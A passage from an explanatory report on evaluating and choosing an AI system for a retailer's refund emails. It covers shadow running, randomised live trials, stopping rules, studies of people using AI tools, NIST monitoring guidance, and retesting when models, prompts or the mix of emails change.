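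(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2) / √0.69 ≈ 0.49

where 0.69 is the variance of the weighted sum of the components. The estimate depends on the test predicting a component equally well in every job that includes it.

Buyers of AI systems can't yet do much of this. Validity generalisation needs dozens of validation studies, and there seem to be none for AI systems in live roles. The capability profiles by Prunty and colleagues resemble synthetic validity, since they split work into parts and match each part to an ability, but they lack the data to show how well each ability predicts performance on each part.

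Transportability is the most realistic of the three. If another retailer has tried one of the finalists on refund emails, its results are useful if both the job and the configuration match. A result from a shop with a 14-day returns policy, an older version of the model and no access to courier photographs may not carry over at all.

### Shadow running and random assignment

A retailer choosing an AI system can have several systems answer the same email and keep the best system, because the test costs little. An employer can't hire every applicant for a post to compare them this way.

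In shadow running, each finalist writes a reply to every live email, but nobody sends these replies, and staff answer the customers as usual. This gives the retailer criterion data on every finalist instead of only the winner, and the comparison is more precise because all the finalists face the same emails. The retailer also no longer needs a validity coefficient, a correlation that would be meaningless across two finalists, because it can directly compare how well they handled several thousand emails.

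Shadow running can't show how customers react, because they never see the finalists' replies. They can't argue with a reply, misunderstand its return instructions, or learn that telling a sad story gets them a refund. To measure these effects, the retailer has to send the finalists' replies to customers and randomly assign each customer to a finalist. If employees chose, they might give the easy cases to the system they trusted less, which would make it look better than it was.

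The retailer should randomly assign each customer, rather than each email, to one of the finalists. If emails were assigned individually, one finalist could refuse a customer a refund on Monday and the other could grant it on Tuesday, and the retailer couldn't tell which of them had caused the customer's third email. The retailer should also assign some customers to staff, because the cut-offs in the last section assumed that staff get 4% of emails wrong, and the trial can check this.

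### A trial for the retailer

Only routine refunds should go live, because neither finalist has met the cut-offs for other kinds of email. The retailer can test those in the shadow stage, where mistakes do no harm.

| Stage | Emails | What happens to the replies | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Every email, answered by both finalists | Nobody sends them | 4 weeks |
| Reviewed replies | 10% of routine refunds, split at random between the finalists | An employee approves or corrects each one before it goes out | 2 weeks |
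| Live replies | 30% of routine refunds, split at random between the finalists and staff | They go out at once, and employees grade a sample later | 8 weeks |

Four weeks of mail would include about 740 safety and legal complaints, compared with 40 in the work sample. For a system that fails 5% of them, the margin of error would shrink from about 7 percentage points to 1.6. Grading both finalists' replies to all of these complaints and all the attempted frauds, plus 300 emails of each other kind, would take about 150 hours and cost $4,600. The shadow stage should also test how well the retailer sorts its mail, because a safety complaint misfiled as a routine refund would later reach a live system.

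In the reviewed stage, the retailer should save each draft before the employee changes it. Otherwise it would be grading its staff's corrections. Reviewers may also start approving drafts without reading them, especially if the first fifty were fine. The retailer can check for this by adding a few drafts with known errors and counting how many of those errors the reviewers catch.

The main outcome should be the share of replies that meet the written standard, including a correct entry in the order system. The retailer can also record the dollar size of refund errors, staff time per case, and whether the customer writes again about the same order within two weeks. Tracking repeat contacts matters because counting finished replies can overstate what a system achieves. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports a similar problem in software, where developers with AI tools wrote much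 more code but did not release correspondingly more new software.

In the work sample, the finalists passed 95% and 97.5% of routine refunds. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 2.5-point gap, the retailer needs about 900 graded replies from each. Eight weeks would provide about 1,300. Grading 900 from each finalist and 900 from staff would cost about $4,050. A gap of that size would mean 175 more errors a month, or $2,625 at $15 each, so the grading would pay for itself within two months if it led the retailer to change its choice.

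The retailer should write down its stopping rules before the live stages begin. If a single serious event occurs, such as a finalist telling a customer to keep using a heater that smokes, the retailer should pause that finalist until someone has found the cause. For ordinary mistakes, the retailer could pause a finalist that fails 8 or more of its first 50 graded replies. This rule would have a 0.3% chance of pausing a system with a true error rate of 5%, and an 81% chance of pausing one with an error rate of 20%.

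Stopping early because one finalist is ahead is riskier. If the two were equally good and the retailer checked for a significant difference at five evenly spaced points, it would have about a 14% chance of finding one, instead of 5%. It can keep the chance at 5% by comparing them only at the end, or by requiring a significance level of about 1.6% at each of the five checks.

Even a careful trial covers only the weeks it runs. A fourteen-week trial starting in February would miss the Christmas rush, and some of the cost of wrongly refunding a fraudster may appear only later, when he tells his friends and they make false claims too.

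### When people use the system

The trial above suits a system that sends its own replies. If people will use the system's output, the retailer has to test the system together with those people.

The clearest evidence comes from medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. Participants read descriptions of medical situations, such as a student with a sudden severe headache. They had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

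When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group named a relevant condition more often than the people using the models, and chose the right course of action about as often.

The information got lost at two points. Participants often left out symptoms, and the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations. When the models did mention one, participants failed to pick it out from the other suggestions, only about a third of which were correct.

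Tests without real users would not have revealed this. The models' scores on medical exam questions about the same conditions were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the models. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients identified a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but their results for each case did not predict those of real people. A retailer testing a chat window should therefore be wary of relying on simulated customers.

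Testing the models without users would also have been a poor way to choose among the three. Command R+ was the weakest when given the full description, at 90.8%, but it mentioned a relevant condition most often in conversation, at 73.2%. The conversation results had margins of error of about 6 points, so the models' ranking in them may be due to chance. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing symptoms. The participants were not ill, and may have read the situations less carefully than people worried about their own health.

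Experienced professionals can also misjudge whether an AI system helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 software developers, working on projects they had known for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each. They expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had saved them 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it.

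That result is now out of date, since the tools were mainly a code editor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. But the gap between belief and measurement is still a good reason not to choose a system by asking pilot staff whether it saves them time.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers. According to METR (2026), the ten returning developers took 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4% less. Both estimates are too uncertain to rule out no effect, and METR thinks the true savings were probably larger. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that more developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the participants also held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it, so the trial missed the work where AI probably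 helped most. Time was hard to measure too, because some developers did other work while an AI agent was running.

The retailer can avoid most of this by assigning emails automatically instead of letting employees choose which ones enter the trial. It could also compare two AI systems with each other, so that nobody has to work without one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this design, in which participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those using Claude Opus 4.6 reached in eight. A buyer choosing between two candidates would want a similar comparison, though the pilot covered only one task.

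### Official guidance on testing before and after deployment

Government bodies now recommend testing both before and after deployment. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on three workshops and 87 papers to write *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. They argue that tests before release are valuable but mostly take place in controlled settings, which can't reproduce the variety of real use. Organisations should therefore monitor a system in use to confirm that it works as expected, catch unforeseen outputs, and notice unexpected effects in new settings.

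Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories. For the retailer, functionality covers whether refunds are still correct, and operations covers whether replies still go out when a server fails. Human factors include whether customers can understand the replies, security covers fraudsters who try to manipulate the system, and compliance covers rules such as where customer data may go. A single retailer mostly can't measure the sixth category, large-scale impacts on people. The document lists open problems, including how often to monitor, rather than procedures.

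NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) proposes four stages for building an assessment around an organisation's own goals. NIST published it in August and took comments until October. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* describes a separate NIST pilot that combines experts' annotations with feedback from human testers. This combination could reveal the kind of failure found in the medical study.

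US federal agencies have firmer obligations. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, an April 2025 OMB memorandum, requires agencies to test an AI system before using it for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. The testing must reflect the results the agency expects in the real world, and the agency must then keep monitoring the system. The memorandum does not bind private retailers or specify how many cases to test or which changes should lead to a new test.

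### What changes after the choice

Psychologists use the term dynamic criteria for job performance that changes over time in ways that alter how well a test predicts it. In *Dynamic Criteria Revisited* (1990), Diana Deadrick and Robert Madigan found that mental ability predicted sewing machine operators' output better over time, while previous experience predicted it less well, presumably because the beginners caught up. The size of the problem is in dispute. Gerald Barrett and his co-authors argued in 1985 that many reported changes in validity were small enough to be due to chance or unreliable measures.

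An AI configuration can change more suddenly, when its maker replaces the model inside it. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, 2023) compared two versions of GPT-4 released three months apart. Accuracy at telling whether a number was prime fell from 84% to 51%, and the share of the model's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, partly because the newer version added formatting marks around the code. A change like that could stop the retailer's order system from reading a refund entry, even if the model had become more capable.

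Many vendors let customers stay on a dated version, which prevents silent changes until the vendor retires it. The retailer should still rerun a fixed set of test emails every week, because its vendor may change other parts of the service. Suppose that on 200 emails, 12 that used to pass now fail and 4 that used to fail now pass. If nothing had changed, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time, so the result doesn't prove there was an update. But the retailer can read the 12 new failures quickly, and if they all involve the same clause of the returns policy, it has probably found a real change.

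The work can also change while the system stays the same. If disputed deliveries rose from 20% to 40% of emails in December and routine refunds fell from 70% to 50%, finalist 1's expected overall pass rate would fall from 91.7% to 88.7%, even though it was no worse at any kind of email. The retailer should therefore track the pass rate for each kind separately.

Different changes call for different retests.

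| Change | What the retailer should do |
|---|---|
| The vendor offers a new version | Run the full email test and the conduct tests, then a short shadow run before switching |
| The vendor retires the current version | Do the same for its replacement and for the best rival systems |
| The weekly test suggests a silent update | Have staff review replies, and run the full email test and the conduct tests |
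| Someone edits the prompt | Rerun the full email test, including kinds the edit wasn't meant to affect, and the conduct tests |
| The system gets a new tool or permission | Run the conduct tests first, then test emails that need the tool |
| The returns policy changes | Correct the written answers, then retest the kinds of email it affects |
| The mix of emails shifts | Recalculate the overall pass rate, and write new test emails only for new kinds of case |
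| Staff start editing the system's drafts | Run a new trial with those staff |

A prompt edit needs a full retest because it can change behavior it wasn't meant to change. An instruction to enforce the thirty-day limit strictly may correct the system's handling of late returns but also make it refuse refunds for faulty kettles, which the policy exempts from the limit. A small edit may not justify a new live trial, but the existing test emails take little effort to rerun.

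The retailer can prepare for the sudden retirement of its chosen system by having the runner-up handle a random 5% of routine refunds. It will then have recent results for a replacement, and it will notice if the runner-up becomes the better system.

Repeated selections would also gradually give the retailer the local validation study it couldn't do at the start. If it tests four configurations every six months and shadow-runs them all on live mail, it will have 24 pairs of test scores and live results after three years. It should compare each configuration only with others from the same round, because otherwise new models beating old ones would inflate the correlation. A correlation of 0.6 would then have a confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.83, or somewhat wider if several models came from the same developer. This would be reasonable evidence that the email test predicts performance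 in the role, but not a precise estimate of how well.
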